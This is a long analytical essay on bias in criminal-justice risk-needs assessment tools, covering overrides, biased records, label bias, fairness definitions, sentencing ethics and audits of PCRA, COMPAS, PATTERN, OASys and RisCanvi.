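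Most people with LSI-R scores are assessed by a probation officer or a member of prison staff rather than a hired expert, so we can't assume that Murrie's effect is the same size in their assessments. But these assessors may well be blamed if someone they rated low risk reoffends, while nobody blames them if someone they rated high risk stays out of trouble.

### Overrides

This worry is easiest to see in overrides, where staff change the risk level that a completed assessment produced. There are good reasons to allow overrides, since no form can cover every relevant circumstance, such as a burglar having just lost the use of his legs.

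Agencies use overrides far more often than such cases could justify. Tafrate and colleagues think overrides should occur in fewer than 10% of cases, and ideally fewer than 5%. The studies that In-Mind reviews found them in 15% to 41% of cases involving non-sexual offences and 33% to 74% of those involving sexual offences. Many overrides come from a blanket policy rather than a judgement about the individual. An agency may put everyone convicted of a sexual offence or domestic violence in a high supervision level, partly to protect itself from criticism if one of them reoffends. The needs on the form then have no effect on the final level, so an eviction can't raise it.

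Overrides make prediction worse on average, whether they come from an officer or from a policy, according to the research that Tafrate and colleagues cite. Experienced officers therefore can't be relied on to correct for unfair points on a form, though they could still do so in particular cases.

These judgements may also be wrong more often for some groups than for others. In-Mind describes a study of juvenile detention decisions in which Black youths were about 33% less likely than white youths to have their risk level lowered. If staff lowered the level for 15 of every 100 white youths, they would lower it for about 10 of every 100 Black youths, leaving five at a higher level than if they had been treated like the white youths. An audit of only the tool's scores would miss this difference.

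Some officers ignore the risk score without overriding it. In an American survey of more than a thousand probation officers, about 40% said they were unlikely to base their decisions on the score. A biased item does little harm when officers ignore the score, but whatever they use instead is even harder to inspect.

### What prison staff add to the record

Prison staff make decisions that assessors later score. The LSI-R includes an item on whether a person has ever been punished for misconduct in an institution. PATTERN, the tool that the US Justice Department developed under the First Step Act, counts disciplinary infractions during the current sentence and lowers the score for completed programmes.

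A finding of misconduct needs much less proof than a conviction. In *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that "some evidence" is enough for a prison to take away a prisoner's good-time credits. Officers also have a good deal of discretion before any hearing. An officer who sees two men shoving each other in a queue can write a report or tell them to stop, and only the report reaches the form. Officers have less discretion over a stabbing than over insolence, so a count of serious violence depends less on the officer's temper than a count of all infractions, and PATTERN uses both.

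Prisoners can complete only the programmes that their prison offers and has room for. A risk tool that rewards completion therefore treats a man who spent his whole sentence on the waiting list for drug treatment the same as a man who refused it. Recording offers and refusals separately would be an easy way to distinguish them.

### Notes written by software

Software has begun to draft some of the records that assessors rely on. The 2025 *AI Action Plan for Justice*, from the Ministry of Justice for England and Wales, described trials of AI that transcribes and summarises probation officers' meetings. This could help people like the kitchen porter by recording his explanation for his dismissal, which might otherwise never reach the file. But the summary could also omit that explanation, recording that he was "dismissed after an argument" but not that his shifts had been changed.

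In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took real case notes on 617 people from a London council, changed only the person's sex, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems in more serious terms than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models date from 2024 and the notes did not concern crime, so the result does not show how current systems treat people on probation. But a probation service could easily use the same method, swapping the names or ethnic groups in its own notes and comparing the summaries before any officer relied on them.

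### Does training help?

RNR's defenders regard most of these problems as reasons to do assessment properly. Tafrate and colleagues criticize offices that train staff in a single workshop, then have them interview clients in noisy rooms while typing the answers. They recommend at least three practice cases with expert review, recorded interviews and regular coaching, so that officers do not develop their own ways of scoring. They also want agencies to record the reason for every override and check whether overrides affect some groups more than others.

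Like Raynor, they prefer structured tools to unaided judgement. They cite research in which courts departed from the recommendations of valid tools and produced racial disparities that following the tools would have eliminated.

This is a good reason to prefer a form to a hunch, but Murrie's experts had forms too. More training in how to agree also won't correct a bad definition or a wrong record. Two officers can learn the same definition of "unsatisfactory" housing and agree on how to score someone sleeping on a cousin's sofa, though the definition may be a bad one. If a psychiatrist has written the wrong diagnosis in the file, two well-trained assessors will both copy it, and the agency will record 100% agreement.

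## If a need predicts reoffending, does it matter how it arose?

The reason a person is out of work can affect how accurately unemployment predicts reoffending, so it can matter even if, as RNR's defenders can argue, a prediction only has to be accurate. It may also matter morally even when the prediction is right. An example with invented numbers separates these two possibilities.

### Two groups and one tool

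Two hypothetical groups, A and B, each contain 100 people with convictions. In each group, 30 people are weakly attached to work, meaning they miss shifts, walk out of jobs or don't look for one. Half of these 30 reoffend. The other 70 are reliable workers, and 20% of them reoffend. That makes 29 reoffenders in each group, 15 from the 30 and 14 from the 70.

In group A, only the 30 weakly attached people are unemployed. In group B, the corresponding 30 are unemployed too, but employers also turn away 20 of the reliable workers because of their ethnicity. Suppose for now that being turned away doesn't change how the 20 behave, so four of them reoffend, as four would have with jobs.

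A developer pools the two groups and builds a tool with a single item, unemployment. Of the 80 unemployed people, 34 reoffend, so the tool gives each of them a risk of 42.5%. Everyone with a job gets 20%. But the actual rate among unemployed people is 50% in group A (15 of 30) and 38% in group B (19 of 50). This is differential prediction, and an auditor can detect it by comparing predicted and actual rates in each group. With groups this small, though, a 12-point gap could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

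The tool also makes group B look more dangerous overall than group A. It predicts about 31 reoffenders in B and 27 in A, when each group has 29.

In this situation, even someone who cares only about accuracy should want to know how the need arose. The 20 workers whom employers turned away have a score of 42.5% but a true risk of 20%. A form that recorded why people were out of work could separate them from the other 30. In practice this would be difficult, since rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, and people who never applied for a job can also say that nobody would hire them.

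The audit works here only because employers treated the two groups differently. If they had turned away ten reliable workers in each group, 17 of the 40 unemployed people in each would reoffend, which is again 42.5%. The tool would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but 20 people would still have scores more than twice their true risk. Calibration checks only the average reoffending rate among people with the same score, so it can't show that some of them have a 50% risk and others a 20% risk.

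### When joblessness itself raises the risk

Suppose instead that being out of work raises anyone's reoffending rate to 50%, perhaps because people without jobs have less to lose. Ten of the 20 rejected workers now reoffend instead of four. Unemployed people in both groups reoffend at 50% and the tool gives them all 50%, so an auditor who checks calibration finds nothing wrong. Group B now has 35 reoffenders to group A's 29, and the employers' refusals to hire caused all six of the extra ones.

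The scores therefore look better calibrated as the refusals do more harm. If joblessness raised the rejected workers' rate only to 35%, unemployed people in group B would reoffend at 44%, and the gap between the groups would be six points instead of 12. If it raised the rejected workers' rate to 50%, the gap would disappear. An agency that took good calibration as proof that employers' prejudice had not affected its scores would be wrong in the case where that prejudice had caused the most crime.

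A comparison of error rates would raise concern, because among people who do not reoffend, the tool gives the high score to 15 of 71 in group A (21%) and 25 of 65 in group B (38%). But the same gap would appear if a factory closure, rather than prejudice, had put the 20 out of work. Such gaps generally arise when a calibrated but imperfect tool scores groups with different rates of reoffending, so they do not identify the cause either. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that a tool without predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where people use it.

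If a prison system holds everyone with the high score, Group B makes up 55% of the reoffenders (35 of 64) but 62.5% of the people held (50 of 80). As van Eijk explains, the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt calls this widening disparity the "ratchet effect". Harcourt stresses that it occurs even if the link between disadvantage and reoffending is real.

### When the records are biased

So far the records have matched what people did. Suppose again that joblessness changes nobody's behaviour, so only four of the 20 rejected workers reoffend. But the rejected workers now spend their days on heavily patrolled streets, and police arrest ten of them. Four of the arrests are for the kind of crime the tool is meant to predict. The other six are mistakes or are for things that police ignore elsewhere, such as drinking in the street. For everyone else, arrests still match offences.

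A developer who uses rearrest as the outcome will find that 50% of unemployed people in each group are rearrested. The tool is calibrated for rearrest, but its estimate for group B's unemployed people is 12 percentage points too high as a prediction of crime.

| What happens to the 20 rejected workers | Reoffend | Recorded as reoffending | Recorded rate among unemployed people, A and B | Tool's estimate |
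|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joblessness has no effect on them | 4 | 4 | 50% and 38% | 42.5% |
| Joblessness raises their risk | 10 | 10 | 50% and 50% | 50% |
| Joblessness has no effect, but police arrest them more | 4 | 10 | 50% and 50% | 50% |

The recorded figures are the same whether joblessness leads these workers to commit crimes or only makes the police more likely to notice them. An audit that uses later arrests as its outcome, as Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) did for the PCRA in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, cannot on its own show which is happening. More years of the same arrest data would not help, so the auditor needs a second measure of what people did.

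Researchers have occasionally measured offending without relying on police records. Cai and colleagues estimated how fast people drove from the movement of their mobile phones, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for speed. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Neither study covered employment, and both concern offences where the police largely choose where to look, whereas they usually learn of a burglary because the victim calls them.

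### More information, worse predictions

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proved that adding an item to a risk score can make the score worse when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the true one ("label bias"). Developers usually assume that an extra item can only help, since a statistical model can give a useless one no weight.

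They begin with simulated people who live in neighbourhoods with more or less policing. Arrests depend partly on behaviour and partly on the neighbourhood. One model predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, and a larger model also uses the neighbourhood. The larger model predicts arrests better, but the smaller model predicts *behaviour* better when the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour.

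Two men each have three past arrests, but one is from a heavily policed area and the other from a lightly policed one. The man from the lightly policed area has probably committed more crimes, because it takes more crimes to be arrested three times where there are few police. He is therefore more likely to offend again but less likely to be arrested for it, so a model that learns from arrests gives him the lower score.

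Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive from this a test for when to leave an item out. An item fails if, among people who are alike on the other items, it is associated with *more* recorded reoffending and *less* actual reoffending, or the reverse. But developers can check only its association with recorded reoffending.

The researchers faced this problem themselves when they turned to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They knew who had been rearrested but not who had reoffended, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions:

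log-odds of reoffending = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (arrest in a heavily policed area)

The number ρ describes how location relates to crime once age and past arrests are known. With this formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if the latest arrest was outside the heavily policed areas. Inside them, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1. The smaller model ranked people better when ρ was negative, and the larger one did when ρ was sufficiently positive. Nobody knows the real value of ρ, so a developer choosing between the models has to make an assumption about it, and the exercise can't show which model is right.

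A second test used medical data that included the true outcome. Health systems often choose patients for extra care by predicting their costs, although the aim is to find the sickest. Removing past spending and demographic details from a cost model reduced its inputs from 150 to 128. The reduced model identified more patients with high needs than the full model at every programme size. It also selected more Black patients, whose spending tends to be lower than that of equally sick white patients. The public version of the data is synthetic, modelled on the original records, but the test is still firmer evidence than a simulation of crime.

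The researchers did not test employment, so these results do not settle that case. In the example with biased arrests, 42.5% of unemployed people and 20% of employed people truly reoffend, so unemployment does predict reoffending, though the tool exaggerates the difference. For a tool with one yes-or-no item, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' general formula implies that including the item reduces the average squared error in predicting real offending as long as the true gap is more than half the recorded gap. Here the true gap is 22.5 points and the recorded gap is 30, so dropping the item would make the predictions worse. Dropping it would help only if employers turned away more than 60 of group B's 70 reliable workers.

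Results are harder to predict for a tool that also counts past arrests. If police have long watched unemployed people more closely, an unemployed man with three arrests may have committed fewer crimes than a working man with three. But weak attachment to work and having less to lose both raise the unemployed man's risk. The case for removing neighbourhood therefore looks stronger than the case for removing employment, at least for accuracy. Among the tools described so far, the closest match is OxRec's neighbourhood entry, though OxRec predicts convictions and gives that entry little weight.

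### Defining fairness by cause

Calibration cannot show where a need came from, so some computer scientists have tried to define fairness in terms of causes. Under *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. If one of the 20 rejected workers had belonged to group A, he would have had a job and a score of 20%. The tool therefore fails this test in every row of the table, including the two where it is calibrated for the recorded outcome.

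If joblessness really does raise the rejected workers' risk, passing the test makes the tool underestimate it. When the developer gives these workers the 20% score they would have had in group A, the tool predicts that four of them will reoffend, but ten do. The developer would also have to know which unemployed people are the rejected workers. Without that information, the nearest substitute is to lower the score of every unemployed person in group B from 50% to 38%, which means scoring people by ethnicity and lowering the scores of the 30 weakly attached people too.

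These methods also need an agreed account of what causes what. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that agreement will be hard to reach. They asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to use ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in bail decisions. Among the 196 experienced online survey workers whose answers they report in detail, 94% thought it fair to use a defendant's own criminal history, 68% substance abuse, 62% the stability of a person's job and living situation, 30% neighbourhood safety and 21% education.

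The respondents also rated each kind of information on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, whether people could change it by choice and whether it caused defendants to breach bail. They disagreed most about the causal properties. But a single simple formula, given a person's eight ratings, correctly predicted 88% of the time whether that person would call the information fair. So people who disagreed about fairness seemed to reason in much the same way, but from different beliefs about the facts.

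Respondents might instead have decided what was fair and then adjusted their other ratings to match. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues partly checked for this by running a separate survey without mentioning fairness, and those respondents rated the eight properties similarly.

The causes also matter for a more practical reason. If joblessness has no effect on the 20 rejected workers, finding them jobs prevents no crime, though it may be worth doing anyway. If joblessness raises their risk to 50%, finding them jobs prevents six of them from reoffending. A score of 50% fits both situations. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) makes a general argument of this kind, objecting that agencies choose treatments from items that developers selected for prediction. It proposes using statistical models to suggest possible causes and then testing those causes, so that agencies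 learn how to reduce risk instead of whom to detain.

This is a fair criticism of how agencies use the tools, and RNR's defenders should find it easy to accept. It is less helpful to a judge who has to decide today whether to release someone.

### Risk and blame

Suppose everyone accepts that joblessness raised the rejected workers' risk to 50% and that the arrest records are correct. A judge has to sentence two men from group B for the same offence. Both are reliable workers with the same record, but one has a job and a score of 20%, while the other was rejected by a prejudiced employer and is unemployed, with a score of 50%. Should the second man spend longer in prison?

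Under Monahan and Skeem's distinction between risk and blame, a judge can accept that a need predicts reoffending without holding the person more to blame for past crime. Williamson's *As Congress Considers Sentencing Reform, What is the Role of Risk?* quotes Monahan as separating people's "moral responsibility for committing crime in the past" from their "empirical likelihood of committing more crime in the future". Monahan came to sentencing from the mental health system, where separating the two is routine. Courts there can commit people to hospital because they are dangerous without finding them at fault, and Monahan says it is not unusual to treat gender as a risk factor.

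Prison, unlike hospital, is a punishment, so most people think blame must limit it. In one solution, developed by the legal scholar Norval Morris, judges use blame to set a range and risk to choose the sentence within it. If the offence deserves two to four years, a man with a job might get two years and a man without one might get four, and neither would get more than he deserves.

The arrangement protects the second man from an excessive sentence, but not from an unequal one. Critics who follow Starr in calling this discrimination can say that an employer's prejudice left him without a job, and that the court has added to the harm by making him serve two extra years because of it. The accuracy of the prediction doesn't answer this objection, because the critics agree that he has become more likely to reoffend but object to lengthening his sentence for that reason.

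A defender of the score can reply that the man's next victim is not responsible for the employer's decision either. If the court releases all 20 rejected workers early, six more of them reoffend than if they had been given jobs, and people are harmed. This is a serious reply, and the unfairness of the score does not answer it. But it holds only if the extra two years would reduce crime. Starr objects that the tools cannot show this, since they estimate a person's risk and not how a particular sentence would change it. A longer sentence could even raise the man's risk, through the cycle of prison and joblessness that van Eijk describes.

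Someone who is more likely to reoffend may even be less to blame. *Affirmative Action in Criminal Justice* discusses the idea that people can hardly deserve criminal blame unless they had a fair opportunity to avoid the crime. If prejudice at work reduced the second man's opportunities, he may be somewhat less to blame for a later offence than the first man would be, even though his score makes him look like the stronger candidate for prison. The paper also considers a narrower view, on which a fair opportunity requires only that nobody was coercing him and that he faced no emergency. On that view, the two men are equally to blame, and the employer's decision affects only the risk.

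American law can support either side. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court has read the Equal Protection Clause as requiring that "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike". A critic will say that the two men are similarly situated because they have done the same things. Monahan and Skeem's side can say that they are not, because one is now much more likely to reoffend. The principle does not define which similarities count. Congress answered part of the question for bail in the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which lists employment among the facts that federal judges should consider.

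Keeping risk and blame apart also depends on how judges use a score. Starr ran a randomised experiment with fictional cases and concluded that the tools would probably lead judges to give risk more weight relative to other factors, as well as replace their rough guesses about risk with better ones. If so, even a judge who fully understands the distinction might pass a sentence that depends more on the employer's decision than it would have without the tool.

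### Which disagreements could data settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could link hiring records to later convictions and see whether people whom employers turned away reoffend as often as other unemployed people or only as often as people with jobs. If they match people with jobs, scoring them as unemployed overstates their risk, and RNR's defenders would have to agree that this is a mistake by the tool's own standard. If they match other unemployed people, the tool is accurate, unless police are more likely to arrest unemployed people for the same conduct. Confidential interviews about offending could help check that. People underreport their crimes in interviews, but this would distort the comparison only if unemployed people did so more or less than people with jobs.

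Linked records would not fully show how joblessness affects reoffending, because the applicants employers reject may differ from those they hire in ways no database captures. Trials that offer jobs or housing to some people at random are better suited to measuring such effects.

Monahan calls it "an open empirical question" whether risk assessment in sentencing worsens racial disparities in imprisonment. Answering it requires comparing the sentences judges pass with a risk score to those they would have passed without one.

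The judge could not learn from such a study how to sentence the two men from group B, because the example already includes every relevant fact. A judge who thinks prison time should depend only on what a person has done would give them the same sentence. If the judge thinks it may also depend on how dangerous a person is, the sentences can differ, but the judge then has to explain why the man who was wronged should serve more time because of the extra danger. Using the score to offer him a job first is easier to justify, because it doesn't require deciding whose fault his unemployment is.

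The survey on bail hints at what the public might think. Respondents who believed that a kind of information depended on race or another protected characteristic were not significantly less likely to call it fair, once the researchers controlled for its other properties. Relevance mattered far more to their judgments of fairness. But the questions did not mention employers who refuse to hire people, and respondents might have answered differently if they had read about the rejected man.

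## What have audits of risk-needs tools found?

Audits of risk-needs tools mostly test whether total scores predict reoffending as well for one group as for another. The tools usually rank people by risk reasonably well within every group, but the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups, and the scores do not always overstate the risk for minorities. Few auditors test the needs separately, and the best-known audits do not trace a recorded need back to the employer, clinician or landlord whose decision led to it.

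Auditors may compare groups by AUC, average scores or error rates, or test for differential prediction. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so readers can't interpret a finding of no bias without knowing which measure the auditor used.

### The federal probation tool

Skeem and Lowenkamp's audit of the PCRA examines the needs in more depth than most audits do. Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which developed the tool, so the audit was not wholly independent. He still advises against using the PCRA for sentencing or release decisions without research on those uses.

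The PCRA has 15 items worth up to 18 points. Nine points are for criminal history, a category that includes age. Three are for employment and education: the highest grade completed, an unstable recent work history and current unemployment. Family and social ties account for another three, recent alcohol and drug problems for two, and low motivation to change for one.

Skeem and Lowenkamp matched each Black person under federal supervision with a white person of the same age and sex who had committed the same type of offence. They followed the resulting 33,074 people for nearly three years on average. Police arrested 31% of the Black group and 24% of the white group for any offence, and 9% and 6% for violence.

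The PCRA ranked Black and white people by risk about equally well, with an AUC for violent arrest of 0.72 for Black people and 0.75 for white people. A given score also meant nearly the same risk of violent arrest for both groups. In the moderate-risk category, police later arrested 16% of Black people and 14% of white people for violence. If anything, the PCRA slightly understated Black people's risk compared with white people's, the opposite of what many critics would expect.

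Matching helps to isolate race, but Black people under federal supervision are younger on average than white people and more often male. In the unmatched sample of 48,475 people, which reflects the population officers assess, white people had 19% lower odds of any arrest than Black people with the same score, and 26% lower odds of a violent arrest. The differential prediction ran in the same direction as in the matched sample but was larger.

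Average scores differed more clearly, at 7.4 for Black people and 6.2 for white people in the matched sample. The gap was 1.1 points with matching and 1.9 without. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the matched gap and employment and education for 28%, while the other needs contributed almost nothing.

Skeem and Lowenkamp take this as evidence against Starr's objection to socioeconomic items, since employment and education explain just 28% of the gap. But those items supply only three of the PCRA's 18 points. Because the groups were matched on age, seven criminal history points could differ between them. Per available point, work and schooling contributed about as much to the gap as criminal history did. The 28% figure might not hold for a tool that gives work and schooling more weight, such as the LS/CMI.

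Skeem and Lowenkamp also tested each type of need separately. Employment and education predicted arrest equally well for Black and white people. Substance use and social networks predicted arrest for any offence better for white people, but there was no such difference for violent arrests. They suggest that being unmarried, one of the social items, may be more common among Black people and so a weaker predictor of arrest.

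Black people tended to be at higher risk of arrest than white people with the same score on any single need. Each test left out criminal history, on which the groups differ, so people with the same employment score could have records of different lengths. The higher risk therefore does not mean that the needs items favour Black people.

### Is it bias predicting bias?

Skeem and Lowenkamp anticipate the objection that biased records might only predict biased arrests. Their main reply is that police have less discretion over violent crime than over drug use or disorder. They cite surveys in which about 60% of robbery victims described their attackers as Black, which is consistent with the arrest figures. They also found that adding criminogenic needs to criminal history improved predictions of violent arrest.

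The evidence on violence gives good reason to doubt that police discretion explains the whole result. The improvement in prediction from adding needs is less relevant to the critics' argument, because if joblessness leads to crime, an employer's prejudice can make the employment item more predictive.

They also dispute Harcourt's description of criminal history as a "proxy for race". Under their strict definition, it would be a proxy only if race were the stronger predictor and criminal history added nothing to it. But criminal history had a correlation of 0.21 with violent arrest, compared with 0.05 for race. It also accounted for 76% of the association between race and violent arrest, which makes it a "mediator", a possible link in a chain from race to later arrest. This is a fair correction of Harcourt's wording, but it doesn't answer much of his complaint. If police arrest Black people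 more readily, those decisions would affect the criminal history that links race to later arrest.

The two researchers draw a similar unsupported conclusion about employment. They say this risk factor is partly within a person's control because unemployment among high-risk people fell from 79% at the first assessment to 49% at the second. The fall shows that the need can change, but not how much of the change came from the person's own actions.

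### The LSI-R and COMPAS

When Skeem and Lowenkamp wrote, there was little evidence on race for other American tools. They cite a review by Desmarais and colleagues of 53 studies of 19 tools, in which only three studies made it possible to compare accuracy by race. In the two studies of the LSI-R, the relation between score and reoffending was almost identical for Black people (odds ratio 1.03) and white people (1.04). The third study found an AUC of 0.69 for both groups on COMPAS. None of the three reported a formal test of differential prediction or the groups' average scores, so they could not show whether an LSI-R score of 25 meant the same risk for a Black person as for a white person.

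COMPAS became the best-known case in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. The developer replied that a given score corresponded to similar reoffending rates in both groups. Both findings can be true, because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

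Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, disagree with ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. They cite earlier work, some of it by one of their own team, in which a formula based only on age produced similar gaps in error rates. This is good evidence that the gaps are not specific to COMPAS. But they also object to the tool's secrecy, and they found that simple formulas, which anyone can read, predicted better.

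The dispute did little to resolve the question about institutional decisions. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* describes the Broward data as containing COMPAS scores, later reoffending, and some demographic and crime-related variables. The data do not include defendants' answers to the 137 questions, so reanalysing the data cannot show whether the questions about work, money or housing were unfair to anyone.

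### PATTERN

Federal prisons in the United States use the risk tool PATTERN, which the First Step Act requires the Justice Department to review every year. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days of programmes they take part in, and those whose PATTERN scores put them in the two lowest risk categories can earn 15. Over a year, the extra credit comes to about 60 days.

The official review published in January 2021 found discrepancies in how the tool's developers had scored and coded its items. NPR found that mistakes and other flaws had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category (Connecticut Public, 2022). The department adopted a rebuilt version in April 2022. It acknowledged that the new version would not solve the problem of racial bias, but it moved the cut-offs between categories, which reduced the racial impact.

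Two outside consultants carried out the fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). They calculated scores for 40,293 people who had left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The main outcome was rearrest or return to federal custody within three years. PATTERN ranked people well by risk, with an AUC of 0.775 for men, but the same score corresponded to different risks for different groups.

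| Group of men | Difference from white men with the same score: any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.6 points lower | 4.9 points higher |
| Hispanic | 4.3 points lower | 1.3 points higher |
| Native American | 12.5 points higher | No significant difference |
| Asian | 9.3 points lower | No significant difference |

Relative to white men, PATTERN overstates Black men's risk of general reoffending and understates their risk of violent reoffending. The overstatement had grown since the previous review. Among men who did not reoffend, the general tool had placed 41% of Black men in its two higher risk categories, compared with 19% of white men.

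The result for Native American men is different. Of those the tool placed in the two lower risk categories, 53% reoffended, a high rate for people labelled "lower risk". Native American men had moderate criminal history scores, with only 10% in the top band, compared with 18% of white men. Yet 72% of Native American men reoffended, compared with 43% of white men. This may be because the federal sentencing guidelines do not count tribal-court convictions towards these scores, which would make some people look safer than they are.

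PATTERN and the PCRA both cover people convicted in federal courts, but their predictions of general reoffending err in different directions for Black people. The tools use different items and weights, and PATTERN also counts returns to custody. A favourable audit of one tool is not evidence about risk assessment in general.

### Needs inside PATTERN

PATTERN has no item for whether someone had a job or a home before prison. In the men's general version, scores run from −22 to 109, and criminal history and age account for 75 points of that 131-point range. Decisions by prison staff affect most of the items that can change, including education, drug treatment, programmes and disciplinary reports.

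On the drug item, a man with no recorded drug problem gets six points off his score. A man with a recorded problem gets nothing off until he completes treatment, which takes off four points if the programme is residential and two if it is not. Even after a residential programme, he therefore scores two points more than a man with no recorded problem.

Records of this kind differ greatly between racial groups. The National Institute of Justice reports that 13% of Native American men had no recorded drug need, compared with 36% of white men. Only 2% of Native American men had completed residential treatment, compared with 6% of white men, and 64% had completed none of the general programmes that the tool counts, compared with 44% of white men. The figures do not show whether these men declined places, were serving sentences too short for a course, or were in prisons with fewer places. The consultants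 published the answers to every item by race, which is unusual and useful, but they tested differential prediction only for the total scores.

They did trace one entry to an institution's rule. PATTERN's developers counted prisoners waiting to start a high-school equivalency course as not participating, but the Bureau of Prisons counts them as participants. On the general tool, the Bureau's rule lowers the risk score of a man on the waiting list by one point and a woman's by three. It seems fair not to penalise someone for a waiting list, but the Bureau now defines the item differently from the version the developers tested.

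According to the review, it is often difficult or impossible to use such statistics to tell genuine group differences from systemic bias in the data. The Bureau has been working with the University of California, Berkeley on a measure of reconviction to replace rearrest. This would exclude arrests that never led to a conviction from the outcome, but it would not correct a mistaken drug entry.

The Bureau uses a separate system, SPARC-13, to identify treatment needs. The Justice Department reviewed that system in 2024, according to GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The annual reviews of PATTERN mainly cover prediction.

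### Canada

In Canada, the argument has centred on Indigenous people. A 2014 meta-analysis by Wilson and Gutierrez found that the Level of Service tools predicted reoffending among Indigenous people, but less accurately than among non-Indigenous people. This is a reason to keep checking the tools' accuracy for both groups.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a life sentence, challenged the federal prison service for assessing him with five tools that it had not shown to be valid for Indigenous people. One was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which includes a diagnosis of personality disorder. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had breached its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known of the concern for years but had not done the research to resolve it.

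The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The ruling matters because it expects a Canadian prison service that has good reason to doubt a tool to check it, rather than wait for a prisoner to prove that its scores are less accurate for his group. A prisoner can rarely prove this, since the agency holds the data. The case did not concern the LSI-R or its items on work and housing, but the duty of accuracy covers any information the service uses about a prisoner.

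Gordon and Webb describe a 2020 review by Cardoso, who found that Indigenous and Black people in federal prisons were more likely than others to receive the worst risk scores. These scores affected their access to programmes and their chances of parole. The difference in scores could reflect real differences in risk, biased records or both, so it does not establish whether the scores are accurate.

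In 2022, Canada's Auditor General examined how prison staff used the scores and found that the prison service placed Indigenous and Black people in higher-security prisons more often than others. Staff were also more likely to override a minimum-security result upwards for Indigenous prisoners. The scale includes "street stability", a judgement of how settled a person's life was before prison. A prisoner can therefore be disadvantaged when an officer scores his life as unsettled, and again when an officer decides that the resulting score is too low.

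### England and Wales

In 2015, the Ministry of Justice published its own comparison of OASys predictions by ethnic group. The predictors ranked white people more accurately than Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity people. Part of the gap arose because the groups contained different mixes of high- and low-risk people. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found that the predictors were less accurate for all the minority groups on non-violent reoffending, and for Black and mixed-ethnicity people on violence.

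Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, drew attention to these findings in 2025 when it reported how many people the ministry was profiling each day. Less accurate ranking means that OASys scores separate future reoffenders from others less well, so more Black people may get a score that is too high or too low. It does not mean that their scores are systematically too high. The results for the overall predictors also do not show whether the questions about accommodation and employment cause the lower accuracy.

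### Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 20 fixed factors with 23 that can change, such as education, and sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff consider the result when they advise on parole and sentence conditions.

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, examined RisCanvi in 2024 but had to rely on interviews and public data. It concluded that the tool was opaque and might be neither fair nor reliable. The company Dribia completed a separate audit the same year, which the Catalan justice department published. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), the Dribia audit's main concerns were that RisCanvi missed a large share of the people who reoffended and that its rate of false alarms differed between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

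Singh and Castillo then tested the tool. They obtained records of 17,542 releases and worked with researchers at the justice department to identify who had returned to prison for a new crime within five years. This takes some care, because a person can also return to prison for a crime committed before the earlier sentence.

RisCanvi's predictions about reoffending were correct for 71.5% of 1,881 people released in 2019. Predicting that no one would reoffend would have been almost as accurate, because 71% did not. RisCanvi's errors were mostly lenient towards prisoners, since it missed 84% of those who reoffended but wrongly flagged only 5% of those who stayed out of prison.

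### Equally accurate tools that disagree

The same researchers studied *model multiplicity*, where many different formulas can predict about equally well. If two such formulas give one prisoner different results, his rating depends on which one the agency happened to choose, and neither formula's overall accuracy can justify that choice.

In theory, two formulas that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about anywhere from no one, if they make all the same mistakes, to 60% of people, if their mistakes never overlap. Singh and Castillo proved a general limit on disagreement for any number of formulas. For 78 formulas that are each wrong 30% of the time, it implies that two chosen at random must agree about at least 57% of people on average.

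Their own 78 formulas agreed much more often than that. Two chosen at random gave the same result for a given prisoner 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of prisoners got the same result from all 78. Most of the disagreement concerned prisoners close to the cut-off. The formulas agreed this often even though their weights for both fixed and changeable factors varied widely.

For about 70% of the 1,881 prisoners, the choice of formula made no difference, so an official's decision about how heavily to weigh a particular need would not have changed their result. For the other 30%, roughly 560 people, at least one equally defensible formula would have put them on the other side of the cutoff. An agency cannot justify the weight it gave to schooling in these prisoners' scores by saying that accuracy required it.

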